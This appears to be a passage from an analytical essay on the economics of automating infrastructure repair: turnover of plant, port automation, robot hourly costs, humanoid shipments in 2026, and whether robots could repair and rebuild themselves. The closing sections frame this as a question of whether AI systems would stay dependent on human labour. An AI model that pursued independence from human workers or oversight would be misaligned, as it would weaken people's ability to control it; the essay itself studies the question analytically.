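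However, rare accidents don't always justify keeping a repair crew. Suppose a site has 1,000 faults a year and pays $200,000 to have technicians on call, or $200 a fault. If redesign means 990 of those faults no longer need human repair, the same contract costs $20,000 for each of the remaining ten. The owner will drop the contract if writing off the damaged equipment costs less than that on average. This might be true of a failed server, but not of a failed main transformer, because the whole site depends on the transformer.

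### Where the work goes

Much of the work that redesign removes from a site reappears elsewhere. A motorized door needs people or machines to make the motor, install it and eventually repair it at a depot. The Chinese company Geely builds Waymo's Ojai vehicles, and Waymo adds its own equipment at a factory in Arizona that it is expanding toward tens of thousands of vehicles a year. Failed servers go to workshops, and those beyond repair go to recycling plants, where somebody has to dismantle them.

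Moving repairs to a workshop makes them easier to automate. In the earlier example of a thousand sites that each need a certain repair four times a year, repairing on site takes a thousand robots, which cost $50 million. If the sites send their failed modules to one workshop, a few robots can do all 4,000 jobs. If design, training and the first robot cost $200,000, and shipping reduces the saving on each repair from $250 to $150, the workshop breaks even after 1,334 jobs, or about four months of work. The robots also work indoors at a fixed bench, where a mistake doesn't cut anyone's power.

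This is a serious problem for Lee's example of the mine in Chile. If the last human job there is repairing pumps, the mine can keep spares and send the broken ones to Santiago, but clearing a rockfall has to be done on site. Redesign can help most with small, standardized equipment that is used in large numbers, and much less with tunnels, foundations and overhead lines.

Replacing equipment instead of repairing it also makes a site depend more on its suppliers. If its factory closed, a satellite network with no repair crew would keep working for a while, but if each satellite lasted five years, the network would lose about a fifth of its original satellites every year.

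## How long would existing infrastructure keep its human crews?

A company can design a new site around robots, but the site will still depend on existing power lines, pipes and substations that people maintain. If robots can't work on that equipment, people will keep their jobs there until the owners replace or refit it, and owners often have good reasons to wait.

### When to scrap a working plant

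The Australian economist Wilfred Salter set out the basic rule in 1960. Old plant stays in use as long as running it costs less than building and running new plant. The original price of the old plant doesn't count, because scrapping it won't bring that money back.

Suppose each unit of output from an old plant costs $100 in fuel, wages and repairs. A new plant would cost $70 per unit to run, but the owner would also need $40 per unit to repay the cost of construction. The total is $110, so the owner keeps the old plant even though the new one is 30% cheaper to run. If the construction cost falls to $25 per unit, the total falls to $95 and the owner replaces the old plant. Even without that fall, wear can make replacement worthwhile. If the old plant's running cost rises by 2% a year, it passes $110 after five years.

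The saving on repair crews is rarely large enough to justify replacing existing infrastructure. Automating the work of all 50 staff at the data center where James Waddy works would be worth about 6% of the cost of a billion-dollar site, so nobody would demolish such a site just to eliminate its technicians' jobs. Owners replace infrastructure for other reasons, and can automate the upkeep when they do.

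Water pipes are an extreme case. Barfuss (2023), in *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada*, surveyed 802 utilities and estimated that mains in the two countries break about 260,000 times a year. The repairs cost about $2.6 billion, or $10,000 each. An average mile of pipe breaks once in nine years, so repairs cost about $1,100 per mile per year. Replacing a mile costs around $1 million by Barfuss's figures, and 5% interest on that is $50,000 a year. A mile of pipe would have to break five times a year for repairs to cost as much as the interest.

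Utilities do replace pipes much sooner than that. Those that set a target for replacement replace a main when it reaches an average of 21 breaks per 100 miles a year, since a break also floods streets, cuts off customers and can let contaminants into the water. The wages of the crew that digs up the pipe have very little effect on the decision.

### How old is the equipment?

The utilities in Barfuss's survey expect their pipes to last 78 years on average. Almost a fifth of the network is past its useful life and still carrying water, up from 8% in 2012. Barfuss cites an estimate that utilities replace their pipes about once every 200 years. An earlier survey from the same university found that they replaced 0.8% of their pipes a year, according to Water Finance & Management. At that rate, replacing the whole network would take 125 years.

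Money is a large part of the reason existing infrastructure is replaced slowly. *Beyond the Replacement Era* (American Water Works Association, 2025) estimates that American drinking-water utilities invest $33.6 billion a year but need to invest $90.2 billion. If customers paid the whole difference, the average household's yearly bill would rise from $429 to $969 by 2050, before inflation.

Power plants are younger. Sweeney and Duquiatan (2022) put the average age of American generating capacity at 28 years, and that of hydroelectric plants at 57. Nuclear reactors average about 44 years, according to *How old are U.S. nuclear power plants*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). The regulator licenses a new reactor for 40 years, but the owner can apply to extend that to 60 years and then to 80. The EIA also reports that coal capacity retired since 2002 was 50 years old on average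 when it closed.

The age of transformers is less certain. NREL, a US government laboratory, estimates in *Distribution Transformer Demand* that the US has 60 to 80 million distribution transformers, the small units that serve homes and businesses, and that about 55% are more than 33 years old. It inferred these ages partly from the ages of buildings. The usual figure for the average age of large transformers is about 40 years. ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet* traced that figure to estimates that industry witnesses gave at a trade hearing in 2011, and nobody has published a count since. Some units have run for more than 70 years.

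Railways can keep their structures even longer. Amtrak's trains between Washington and New York still pass through a Baltimore tunnel that opened in 1873. Data center owners replace their servers much sooner. In 2025 Amazon began writing off some of its servers over five years instead of six, while Meta lengthened its period to five and a half. The buildings, cooling systems and power equipment last much longer, so a data center's owner could adopt robot-friendly servers long before replacing its cooling pumps.

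None of these ages shows when equipment will be replaced. The average age of American generating capacity stayed at 28 years from 2021 to 2022 because new plants offset the aging of the surviving ones. If a utility doubled the size of a 40-year-old network in one year, the average age would fall to 20 even though all the old equipment was still in place.

Even an announced retirement date may be a poor guide to when a plant will close. EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026) reports that American coal plant owners began 2025 with plans to retire 8.5 gigawatts. They retired 2.6, delayed 4.8 and cancelled plans to retire the other 1.1. The retired plants made up 1.5% of the coal fleet, compared with 6.5% in 2022. Retirements were low partly because the Department of Energy ordered several plants to stay available in case the grid needed them.

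Slow supply can also delay replacement. In the second quarter of 2025, the average lead time for a large transformer was 128 weeks, according to a survey that ReliaMag cites. An owner who decides to replace a transformer may therefore need a crew to maintain the old one for about two and a half more years.

### What happened when ports automated

Container ports have tried automating both new terminals and existing ones. Ports should be easier to automate than most infrastructure, because they move standard boxes around flat, fenced sites. Rotterdam began automating in the early 1990s.

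Port automation has still been slow. *Container Port Automation*, a 2021 report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, counted 53 terminals with some automation, or about 4% of the world's capacity, and none with full automation. According to Freight News's summary of the findings, automated terminals spent less on labor but more on capital, and were no more productive than conventional ones. A port's size, location and organization mattered more. Automated terminals also coped poorly with peaks in traffic, according to Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), and the report recommended more flexible labor arrangements. Timothy Lee also expects flexibility to remain people's advantage.

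*Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes an American terminal operator that automated when it acquired undeveloped land next to its terminal. Its officials said they might not have automated otherwise, because building over a working site is costly and difficult. The new equipment needed fewer workers, but the expansion brought in enough traffic to create hundreds of jobs.

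The other operator spent ten years rebuilding its existing terminals into a single automated one and had to shut down for part of that time. Officials said that capacity doubled and that the terminal became the most productive in the country. The rebuild eliminated some dockworkers' jobs and created more skilled ones, and total labor costs rose, partly because the terminal was handling more cargo. The automated equipment also broke down more often than the conventional machines.

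That success is not typical. Two other operators told GAO that their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment after several years. Another tried remote-controlled cranes in its yard, found them slower and went back to the old ones. GAO got its evidence from interviews and found too little published research to draw broad conclusions.

Fortune (2018) reported that automating the 210-acre TraPac port terminal in Los Angeles would cost more than $1 billion, and a larger project in Long Beach more than $1.3 billion. Some operators told GAO that cargo-handling equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself, by which time it would be nearing the end of its life. McKinsey estimates that to justify the investment, even an automated terminal built on new land has to cut operating costs by 25%, or cut them by 10% and raise productivity by 30%.

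Building an automated port from scratch is usually cheaper than converting a working one, according to the International Transport Workers' Federation (2025), which represents dockworkers' unions. But it says suitable sites are scarce, so most automation takes place in existing ports, where construction disrupts operations. *Desktop Research into Historic Automation Projects of Brownfield Container Terminals* surveyed operators that had converted terminals, and they named keeping the port open as one of the main challenges. Most had automated only the equipment in the storage yard and left the rest to people, which also caused fewer labor disputes.

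Studies agree less about jobs. A study for the dockworkers' union found that automation at two terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. Nacht and Henry (2022), in a report published by the employers' association, concluded that automation had added work at the same ports. Both could be right, because traffic can grow faster than the labor needed per container falls. If each container takes 5% less labor and traffic grows by 10%, total work rises by 4.5%. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that changes in trade may outweigh automation's effect on jobs.

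The remaining work has moved toward repair. Caltrans, California's transportation department, reports that ports with more electric and automated equipment need fewer diesel mechanics and more high-voltage electricians and IT technicians. People also handle situations the machines aren't programmed for. Thirty years of port automation have therefore done much more to replace crane drivers than crane repair workers.

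### Why refits cost so much

A power plant or chemical works is harder to refit than a port, since its parts are less alike and the owner can rarely fence off half the site. Engineers first have to find out what is there, because after decades of repairs the drawings may be missing or wrong. Water utilities often know little about their own pipes, and only 44% of those Barfuss surveyed regularly assess the condition of their mains.

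New machines have to work with old controls from several manufacturers, some of which may no longer exist. Few of these problems recur at the next site, so the owner can't spread the cost of solving them over as many sites as the cost of training a robot. Even simple equipment varies widely. NREL reports that utilities order distribution transformers in so many sizes, voltages and mountings that the variety holds back production.

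Safety approval slows the automation of existing infrastructure. A Duke Energy reactor at Oconee, South Carolina, had been running since 1973 when the company replaced its analog protection system with a digital one in 2011. The regulator had taken about two years to approve the new design. The control room kept its staff after the refit, because American rules require licensed operators on every shift.

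The largest cost of an automation refit may be lost output. The owner of the Centralia coal plant in Washington state plans to convert a 670-megawatt unit to natural gas by 2028 instead of closing it, according to EIA. Suppose a unit of that size runs at 60% of its capacity and earns $15 per megawatt-hour after paying for fuel. Each month of shutdown then costs about $4.4 million, as much as a year's pay for 44 workers at $100,000 each. If the refit took six months and removed 44 jobs, the owner would need six years of saved pay to recover the lost earnings. Doing the work during planned shutdowns would reduce that loss but spread the project over many years.

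Retrofits can also keep old plants open longer. The United States Energy Association's *Modernizing the U.S. Coal Fleet* presents retrofits and digital upgrades as ways to extend the lives of coal plants. Suppose a plant with 50 maintenance workers would close in five years, but a retrofit would keep it open for 15 with a crew of 30. The retrofit would increase the remaining maintenance work from 250 worker-years to 450.

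### How quickly does new plant outnumber old?

The rate at which owners retire and replace buildings and equipment is called capital-stock turnover. If owners retire a fraction *r* of the original stock each year and the total grows at a rate *g*, the share of the stock that is new after *t* years is

1 − (1 − *rt*)/(1 + *g*)^*t*.

With *r* at 2.5%, a quarter of the original stock is gone after ten years. If the total doesn't grow, new plant makes up a quarter of it by then. If the total grows by 10% a year, it reaches 2.59 times its original size, with surviving old plant making up 29% of it and new plant 71%.

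Growth reduces the original sites' share of the total but doesn't close any of them. Three-quarters of those sites still exist after ten years, and if each needs the same crew as before, three-quarters of the original jobs remain. Whether the new sites' 71% share matters more than those jobs depends on whether the new sites can run without the old ones.

New plant may need people as well. If builders wait five years before designing sites for robots, only 43% of the stock suits robots by the tenth year, and the amount of plant that needs human crews is 49% larger than at the start. A building boom that comes before the robots will therefore increase the work left to people.

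American data centers are growing quickly enough that much of their capacity could be new within a decade. NREL cites scenarios in which their electricity use grows by 3.7% to 15% a year until 2030. If growth continued at those rates for ten years and 2.5% of the original capacity retired each year, 48% to 81% of capacity would be new. NREL also used an international forecast to estimate that the transformer capacity serving data centers would rise from 57 gigawatts in 2022 to 74 in 2026, nearly 7% a year. At that pace, 61% would be new after a decade. These forecasts date from 2024 or earlier, and the construction boom since then could easily make the share higher.

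The grid that supplies those data centers is changing much more slowly. Each year, utilities add or replace distribution transformers equal to 2.5 to 3% of the stock. After ten years, only 20 to 30% of the transformers would be new, depending on how many of the purchases were replacements. A data center with no equipment older than five years may draw power through a substation from the 1970s. Some developers rely less on the grid by generating electricity on site, as xAI has done with gas turbines in Memphis, but they still depend on pipelines for the gas.

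Rapid growth can even delay the retirement of old plants. If data centers need more electricity than new plants can supply, the price of electricity rises, and it pays to keep plants open that would otherwise have closed. In Salter's example, an old plant with a running cost of $100 would survive competition from $95 plants until builders could put up enough of them.

### Would robots have to wait for new buildings?

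Some researchers expect new technology to spread slowly even when replacing equipment is easy. In his conference talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides progress into better methods, products that use them, early adoption, and adaptation, when organizations change how they work. He expects adaptation to AI to take decades.

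His main example is the electric factory. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners tried replacing the engine with an electric power source, which did not work well. The large gains came from supplying power wherever the work needed it and rearranging the whole factory around an assembly line, which took 40 years to develop. AT&T's slow replacement of its telephone operators followed a similar course.

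Narayanan also argues that an AI agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without people, and handling tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. The tests covered software agents, but a robot that replaced a substation crew would need all three properties.

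Ajeya Cotra's forecast suggests that owners could replace human crews without waiting for the old plant to wear out. Existing ladders, doors and valves suit a human body, so a sufficiently capable general-purpose robot could use them without a refit. A robot that did a technician's whole job would save the owner that wage as soon as it started work, whereas factory owners gained little from electricity until they moved their machines.

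Robots like these could even keep old plants in service longer. Suppose $10 of the old plant's $100 running cost goes to its repair crew, and robots can do the same work for $4. The running cost falls to $94, below the $95 full cost of a new plant already designed for robots, so the owner keeps the old plant and dismisses the crew.

Robots could replace the crews of existing infrastructure without a refit only if they could do the whole job. If they could do only part of it, the owner would still have to keep a technician until the equipment was refitted or replaced. On old outdoor power lines, most repair robots still need an operator. A robot with good cameras could cope with missing drawings better than a fixed machine could, and it could start work without a long shutdown. It would still need safety approval, though approval for one model might cover many sites.

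Slow turnover delays automation but doesn't prevent it permanently. If no robot could ever work in an old site and owners retired 2.5% of today's stock each year, all of it would be gone in 40 years, ten years before Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI. At the rate utilities replace water pipes, it would take 125 to 200 years. The delay would become permanent only if owners kept building sites that need people. For example, a substation that opens in 2027 with no room for a robot could still need a human crew in 2067.

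## When would a robot cost less than a repair worker?

Even if a robot could climb the ladders and turn the valves at an old site, the owner would have little reason to buy it unless its work cost less than a technician's. The cost of its work depends on the robot's price, how long it lasts, how fast it works and how much help it needs.

### The cost of an hour's work

Let *P* be the price of a robot and *L* the number of hours it works before it wears out. Each hour also costs *u* for upkeep, *e* for energy and *s* for supervision. If the robot works at a fraction *v* of a person's speed, the cost of getting an hour's human work out of it is

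*C* = (*P*/*L* + *u* + *e* + *s*)/*v*.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and lasts 10,000 hours, so the purchase comes to $5 an hour. Adding $3 for upkeep, $0.50 for energy and $4 for supervision brings the total to $12.50 an hour. If the robot works at half a technician's speed, it needs two hours to do what the technician does in one, so it costs less only if the technician costs more than $25 an hour. If the robot wears out after 2,000 hours, that threshold rises to $65.

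According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay in May 2024 was roughly $30 an hour for electricians and industrial machinery mechanics and $45 for power-line workers. Benefits make up about 30% of what private American employers pay for labor, so the full hourly costs are nearer $43 and $64. The robot that lasts 10,000 hours costs much less per hour than any of these workers, and the one that lasts 2,000 hours costs slightly more than the line worker. A $50,000 robot has to last about 3,600 hours to match the cost of a mechanic, assuming it can do the mechanic's whole job.

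Speed affects every part of the cost. The 10,000-hour robot costs $12.50 to do the work a person does in an hour if it works at human speed, and $50 if it works at a quarter of that speed.

These figures also assume that the robot is used often. Robots age even when idle, because seals harden and manufacturers stop supporting old models. If a robot stays at one site for five years and works 200 hours a year, it works only 1,000 hours in total, and its cost rises to $115 per hour. But a technician who drives two hours for every hour of repair costs $129 per hour of repair at the mechanic's rate. A robot that is idle most of the time could therefore still be worth having at a remote site.

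Sending a robot from site to site keeps it busier, but a person may have to drive it there and wait. In that case, a repair that takes a technician one hour requires two hours of driving and two of robot work. The driver costs $172 and the robot $25, compared with $129 for a technician who drives out and does the job. Excluding the cost of the vehicle, a traveling robot saves money only if the vehicle drives itself or the driver can do other work during the repair.

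### Prices in 2026

The Chinese company Unitree had to publish its sales figures when it listed its shares in 2026. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* reports that Unitree sold five humanoids in 2023 for nearly 600,000 yuan each, and 410 in 2024 for an average of 260,700 yuan. KrASIA's *What is the secret behind Unitree's high gross margins?* gives an average price of 167,600 yuan, or about $24,000, for the first nine months of 2025. Part of the fall came from selling smaller models, so the averages overstate how much cheaper any one robot became.

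Other humanoids cost more. MERICS's *Embodied AI*, from a German institute that studies China, puts the average Chinese humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan, or about $43,000 to $72,000. Comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to more than $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. With the other costs unchanged, an hour's human work from robots at three of these prices would cost:

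| Price of the robot | If it lasts 10,000 hours | If it lasts 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $24,000 | $20 | $39 |
| $50,000 | $25 | $65 |
| $130,000 | $41 | $145 |

A long-lived robot that sells for $130,000 costs about as much per hour as a short-lived one that sells for $24,000. Even if the robot were free, upkeep, energy and supervision would cost $15 an hour.

Robots are therefore more likely to become worthwhile first where wages are high. Guotai Securities, a Chinese broker cited by MERICS, calculates that a buyer who wants the money back in two years could pay 160,000 yuan for a humanoid that replaces a worker costing 80,000 yuan a year. Unitree's average price is already close to that. But the founder of UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says humanoids in factories are only half as efficient as people. At that rate, a robot working a single shift replaces half a worker, so the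 buyer could pay only 80,000 yuan for it, even ignoring running costs, and it would have to work two shifts to justify 160,000.

At 80,000 yuan for 2,000 hours, the Chinese worker costs about $5.80 an hour. Even a robot that was free to buy would cost $15 an hour to supervise and repair. Supervision and repairs would be cheaper in China, but they would have to be much cheaper for the robot to cost as little as the worker.

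### How many robots, and for what?

The market research firm Counterpoint estimated that 16,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). Its newer count is more than 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter (Vedomosti, *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*, 2026).

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. Counterpoint counted 22,000, while TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry group's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone. The counts may differ partly because not all of them treat two-armed robots on wheels as humanoids. Shipments have grown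 rapidly by any of these counts, and production no longer looks like the main obstacle to trying robots in repair work.

Few of the robots do industrial work, however. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) estimates that over 60% went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% guided or served customers, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, about 4,000 robots between the two. That leaves less than 3% for everything else, including repair.

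Conventional robots are far more common than humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's statistics body, counted more than 600,000 industrial robots installed in 2025 and 5 million in use. In Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), Ben Armstrong of MIT calls humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. Timothy Lee makes the same argument about factories. The argument is weaker for repair because a factory can bring parts to a fixed robot, while a repair robot has to go to the fault.

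The same article describes a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where a humanoid made by the American company Figure moves components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, a logistics executive at BMW, said that such robots were still slower than people but improving quickly. His comment and the remark from UBTech's founder make half of human speed a reasonable assumption for simple handling. That assumption is probably too optimistic for repair, where a robot may have to stop and work out why a cover won't come off.

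### Breakdowns, batteries and supervisors

The upkeep cost of $3 an hour is the least certain number in the example. It could mean the robot breaks down every 500 hours and each repair costs $1,500. Lee worries about a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor grinds down and the robot has to go back to the factory. If it works 100 hours in that week and the repair still costs $1,500, upkeep rises to $15 an hour. The cost of having the robot do what a person does in an hour then rises from $25 to $49, even if the robot still lasts 10,000 hours.

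Manufacturers seldom publish how long their robots run, on average, between failures. The best recent evidence is a test that Figure announced in October 2026. Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026) reports that one of Figure's robots walked on a treadmill for nine days, covering 348 miles in 1.2 million steps. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, said the purpose was to run the robot until it broke and find faults that short demonstrations miss.

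Even if nothing failed in the nine days (216 hours), a standard calculation that assumes a constant risk of failure would give 95% confidence only that the average time between failures is above 72 hours. The test is therefore too short to rule out Lee's 100-hour robot. The robot in the test also walked on a flat belt with a power cable attached, which puts little strain on the hands and none on the battery.

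Batteries have improved much more clearly. In March 2025 Agility Robotics, an American company, said the battery of its warehouse robot Digit lasted up to four hours. Ticong's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (2026) reports that the company wanted the next version to work more than 20 hours a day, using new batteries and rapid charging. The company unveiled that robot in September, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robot humanoïde Digit 5* (2026) gives its charging time as nine minutes.

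Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists four hours of battery life for the company's humanoid robot, or two hours with heavy lifting, but the robot can change its own battery in three minutes. Even with heavy lifting, it would lose less than 3% of its time to battery changes, so short battery life is a minor drawback in a building with a charging station. At a remote substation, somebody has to bring spare batteries or install a charger.

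Weight may be a greater problem than battery life on old sites. Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms, and many American ladders have a limit of 113 or 136 kilograms, including tools. A robot of that weight would be too heavy for the 113-kilogram ladders and could carry at most 7 kilograms of tools on the others. Atlas weighs 90 kilograms, which is much closer to a person's weight.

The $4 for supervision assumes that one person who costs $40 an hour looks after ten robots. Boston Dynamics advertises "minimal supervision" for Atlas but gives no ratio. If each robot needs its own operator, as on most live power lines, the cost of having robots do an hour's worth of human work rises to $97, which doesn't save money at ordinary wages. The robot costs less than the mechanic at $43 only if one supervisor looks after more than three robots.

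### What happens as factories build more?

Manufacturers usually get better at making a product the more of it they have made. A learning curve describes this as a steady percentage fall in cost each time cumulative output doubles. If the cost is now *C*₀ and falls by a share *r* with each doubling, then after *d* doublings it is

*C*₀(1 − *r*)^*d*.

Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. Unitree's sales record is too short to give more than a rough estimate of the equivalent rate for its humanoid robots. The company's total humanoid sales rose from 415 at the end of 2024 to 5,632 at the end of 2025, nearly four doublings, according to the prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) gives its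 2025 humanoid revenue as 868 million yuan, or about 166,000 yuan per robot sold that year. Compared with the 2024 average, the price fell by about 11% per doubling.

This fall is in the selling price rather than the production cost, and the smaller models account for some of it. But Unitree earns a gross margin of about 60% on its core business. If its humanoids earn the same margin, each costs the company about 66,000 yuan to make, and competition could push prices down a long way even if the robots become no cheaper to produce.

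Lee thinks replacing people would take at least 100 million robots. Counterpoint estimates that manufacturers have shipped about 54,000 humanoids since the start of 2025, so reaching 100 million would take about 11 doublings. If the cost of a $50,000 robot fell by 11% with each doubling, which is Unitree's rate, it would end up at about $14,000. At the solar industry's rate of 20%, it would end up at about $4,300.

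Eleven doublings at one a year would take until about 2037, and output is currently growing faster than that. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, had deployed more than 5,000 robots by early 2026 and had produced 20,000 in total by September. But demand from shows and laboratories can't sustain this pace for a decade, because buyers will want millions of robots only if the robots do useful work.

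Once robots cost a few tens of thousands of dollars and last for years, engineers can save more by making them faster and more independent than by making them cheaper. Cutting a robot's price from $50,000 to $4,300 lowers the cost of having it do an hour's worth of human work from $25 to about $16. Doubling its speed to match a person's would lower that cost to $12.50, even at the original price.

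Learning curves describe the cost of making a product, so they don't predict those improvements. A robot can become much less expensive to make and still break every week. Lee accepts that costs fall predictably once mass production starts, but he doesn't think reliability improves as predictably. He compares it to Waymo's software, which handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, when nobody could say how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

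Engineers have a similar rule for reliability. In the 1960s J. T. Duane of General Electric found that the average time between failures tends to grow as a power of total operating hours, provided that engineers keep finding and fixing the causes. The power is often between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.4, making a robot ten times as reliable takes about 300 times as many operating hours. A large fleet can accumulate hours quickly, so this could happen within several years. But engineers will learn little from robots dancing on stage about how a wrist wears when it loosens bolts all day.

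There is no comparable rule for dexterity. Building more copies of a robot hand lowers its cost but doesn't improve its sense of touch. A larger market can fund research into better hands, but nobody can calculate how much they will improve with each doubling of production.

### Hands or software?

Cotra and Lee disagree about why today's humanoids are not more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are far behind ours. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to hold something without crushing it. Lee thinks dancing is easier for a robot than this kind of grip, even though it looks harder, because dancing is mostly a matter of physics. The human body can also work for decades and heal from small injuries such as a cut finger.

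Clara Collier, who moderated their debate, said the roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a similar argument. She said he doubts that existing sensors can record what a skilled hand feels, which would leave engineers without the data to train a robot's touch. Collier added that others expect robots to manage with different senses, much as self-driving cars use lidar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes.

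Cotra thinks control software is the tighter limit, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. She is less sure about robot hands and wants to know whether someone with $100 million could build a great one today. If so, good hands are rare because few customers would pay for them, and a growing market should make them cheaper. If nobody knows how to build one, Lee's position is much stronger.

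MERICS reports that Chinese humanoids struggle with delicate work such as assembling cables and inserting small parts, which is a large part of many repairs. The cause could be hands that can't sense the connector or software that can't use the touch data. This evidence doesn't establish when a robot would cost less than a repair worker.

Having a skilled person control the robot would help distinguish between these explanations. If the operator can complete the repair using only the robot's cameras, sensors and hands, the body is good enough and the software is the limit. If the operator fails too, better software alone probably won't be enough. Operators passed this test with special-purpose arms inside the JET fusion reactor and on live power lines, which supports Cotra's view for those jobs. Atlas, a humanoid, can be controlled remotely through virtual reality, so its owners could try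 the same test on ordinary repairs.

Several developments in 2026 make Lee's doubts about hardware less persuasive. He described a prototype that might cost a million dollars and run for an hour or two before its battery died, while robots on sale now cost far less and run for longer. Atlas also has touch sensors in its fingers and palms, though they may not be as good as a person's. Lee's case remains strongest on durability, because a nine-day walk is far short of 10,000 hours of work.

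Robot software also shows signs of progress. *The global humanoid robot index* (2026), from the trade site HumanoidMegaHub, reported in December that Amazon was running a 62-billion-parameter robot model on 500 robots. Boston Dynamics advertises that its Atlas robot can adapt to a customer's task in less than a day and that a skill one robot learns can be shared with the whole fleet. This sales material describes factory and warehouse work. If the claims also held for repair, teaching robots rare jobs would cost much less.

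Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if owners redesigned their machines, for example with bigger knobs. He therefore said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoids to ship in 2026, about three times as many as in 2025. That is only slight evidence for Cotra's view while most buyers want robots for shows and research. A few thousand humanoids doing paid maintenance would be much stronger evidence.

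### Who repairs the robots?

Robots also need repairs, so some of the human work they replace will return as robot maintenance. Suppose a firm replaces 1,000 technicians with 2,000 robots that work the same hours at half the speed. With one supervisor for every ten robots, it needs 200 supervisors. If each robot needs five hours of human repair for every 500 hours it works, the firm also needs 20 repairers, for a total of 220 people instead of 1,000. If each robot needs five hours of repair for every 100 hours it works, the firm needs 100 repairers, and the total rises to 300.

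Carmakers expect humanoids to create skilled jobs in robot maintenance, while labor representatives fear there will be fewer jobs overall, and in this example both are right. Robots might take over this repair work too, since a broken robot, like a failed server, can go to a workshop. Atlas has modules that its owner can replace on site, and Boston Dynamics offers to certify customers to do their own repairs. One robot could in principle replace another's arm, as a data center robot swaps a server, but someone would still have to repair or recycle the worn arm.

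For robots to maintain their own numbers without people, they would have to repair each other and also build replacements. Let *ρ* be the robot-hours of repair that an hour of robot work makes necessary, and *b* the robot-hours needed to build a new robot, including the mining, the parts and the upkeep of the factories. A robot that lasts *L* hours needs *ρL* hours of repair and *b* hours for its replacement. The fleet can supply this labor and have some left over for other work only if *ρL* + *b* is less than *L*, or

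*ρ* + *b*/*L* < 1.

The repair condition is easy to satisfy. If a robot needs a repair every 500 hours that would take a human five hours, robots working at half human speed would take ten, so *ρ* is only 0.02. Even with a breakdown every 100 hours, *ρ* is 0.1.

Building replacements is harder. A rough estimate assumes that all of the 66,000 yuan it may cost Unitree to make a humanoid ultimately pays for labor, at 40 yuan an hour. Building one robot would then take about 1,650 hours of human work, or 3,300 hours of work by robots at half human speed. If robots last 10,000 hours, the left side of the condition comes to about 0.35, which leaves the fleet nearly two-thirds of its time for other work. If they last 2,000 hours, it comes to about 1.7, and the robots wear out faster than they can replace themselves. Durability matters even more here than for the hourly cost. Robots good enough to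 do all this work might also take much longer to build than Unitree's.

Even with enough robot-hours, robots must also be able to do every necessary step. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that human labor has always complemented machines. If only people can make a part that every robot needs, production stops once the stock of that part runs out. For example, one German and two Japanese companies supply Chinese manufacturers with 90% of the special ball screws that some robots use for precise movement. Robots would have to run those factories or build robots that don't need the screws. A rare fault that only a person can repair would not stop the robots from maintaining their numbers, since they could scrap the broken robot and build another.

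## Would leftover human jobs keep AI dependent on people?

Even if robots could one day keep the grid, the chip factories and each other running, people might still do much of the work because they cost less. AI systems would then have an economic dependence on people, relying on them because they are cheaper than the available alternative. This is weaker than today's technical dependence, in which AI systems rely on people because no machine can do the work at any price.

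### When robots cost three times as much

The data center in Ashburn where James Waddy works has about 50 staff, who would cost $5 million a year at $100,000 each. If robots could do all their work for $15 million, the operator would have no reason to buy them, and the staff would keep their jobs.

If the staff all left and the robots were available, the operator's costs would rise by $10 million a year. Repaying a billion-dollar site over 20 years at 5% interest takes about $80 million a year, so the total would go from $85 million to $95 million, an increase of 12%. (Electricity would add to both totals and make the percentage smaller.) In general, if wages are a share *s* of all costs and robots cost *m* times as much as people, losing the people raises costs by a fraction

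*s*(*m* − 1).

Computing would become more expensive, but the servers would keep running. They would stop only if the staff had been doing an essential job that no robot could do, or if robots cost too much for the site to be worth running.

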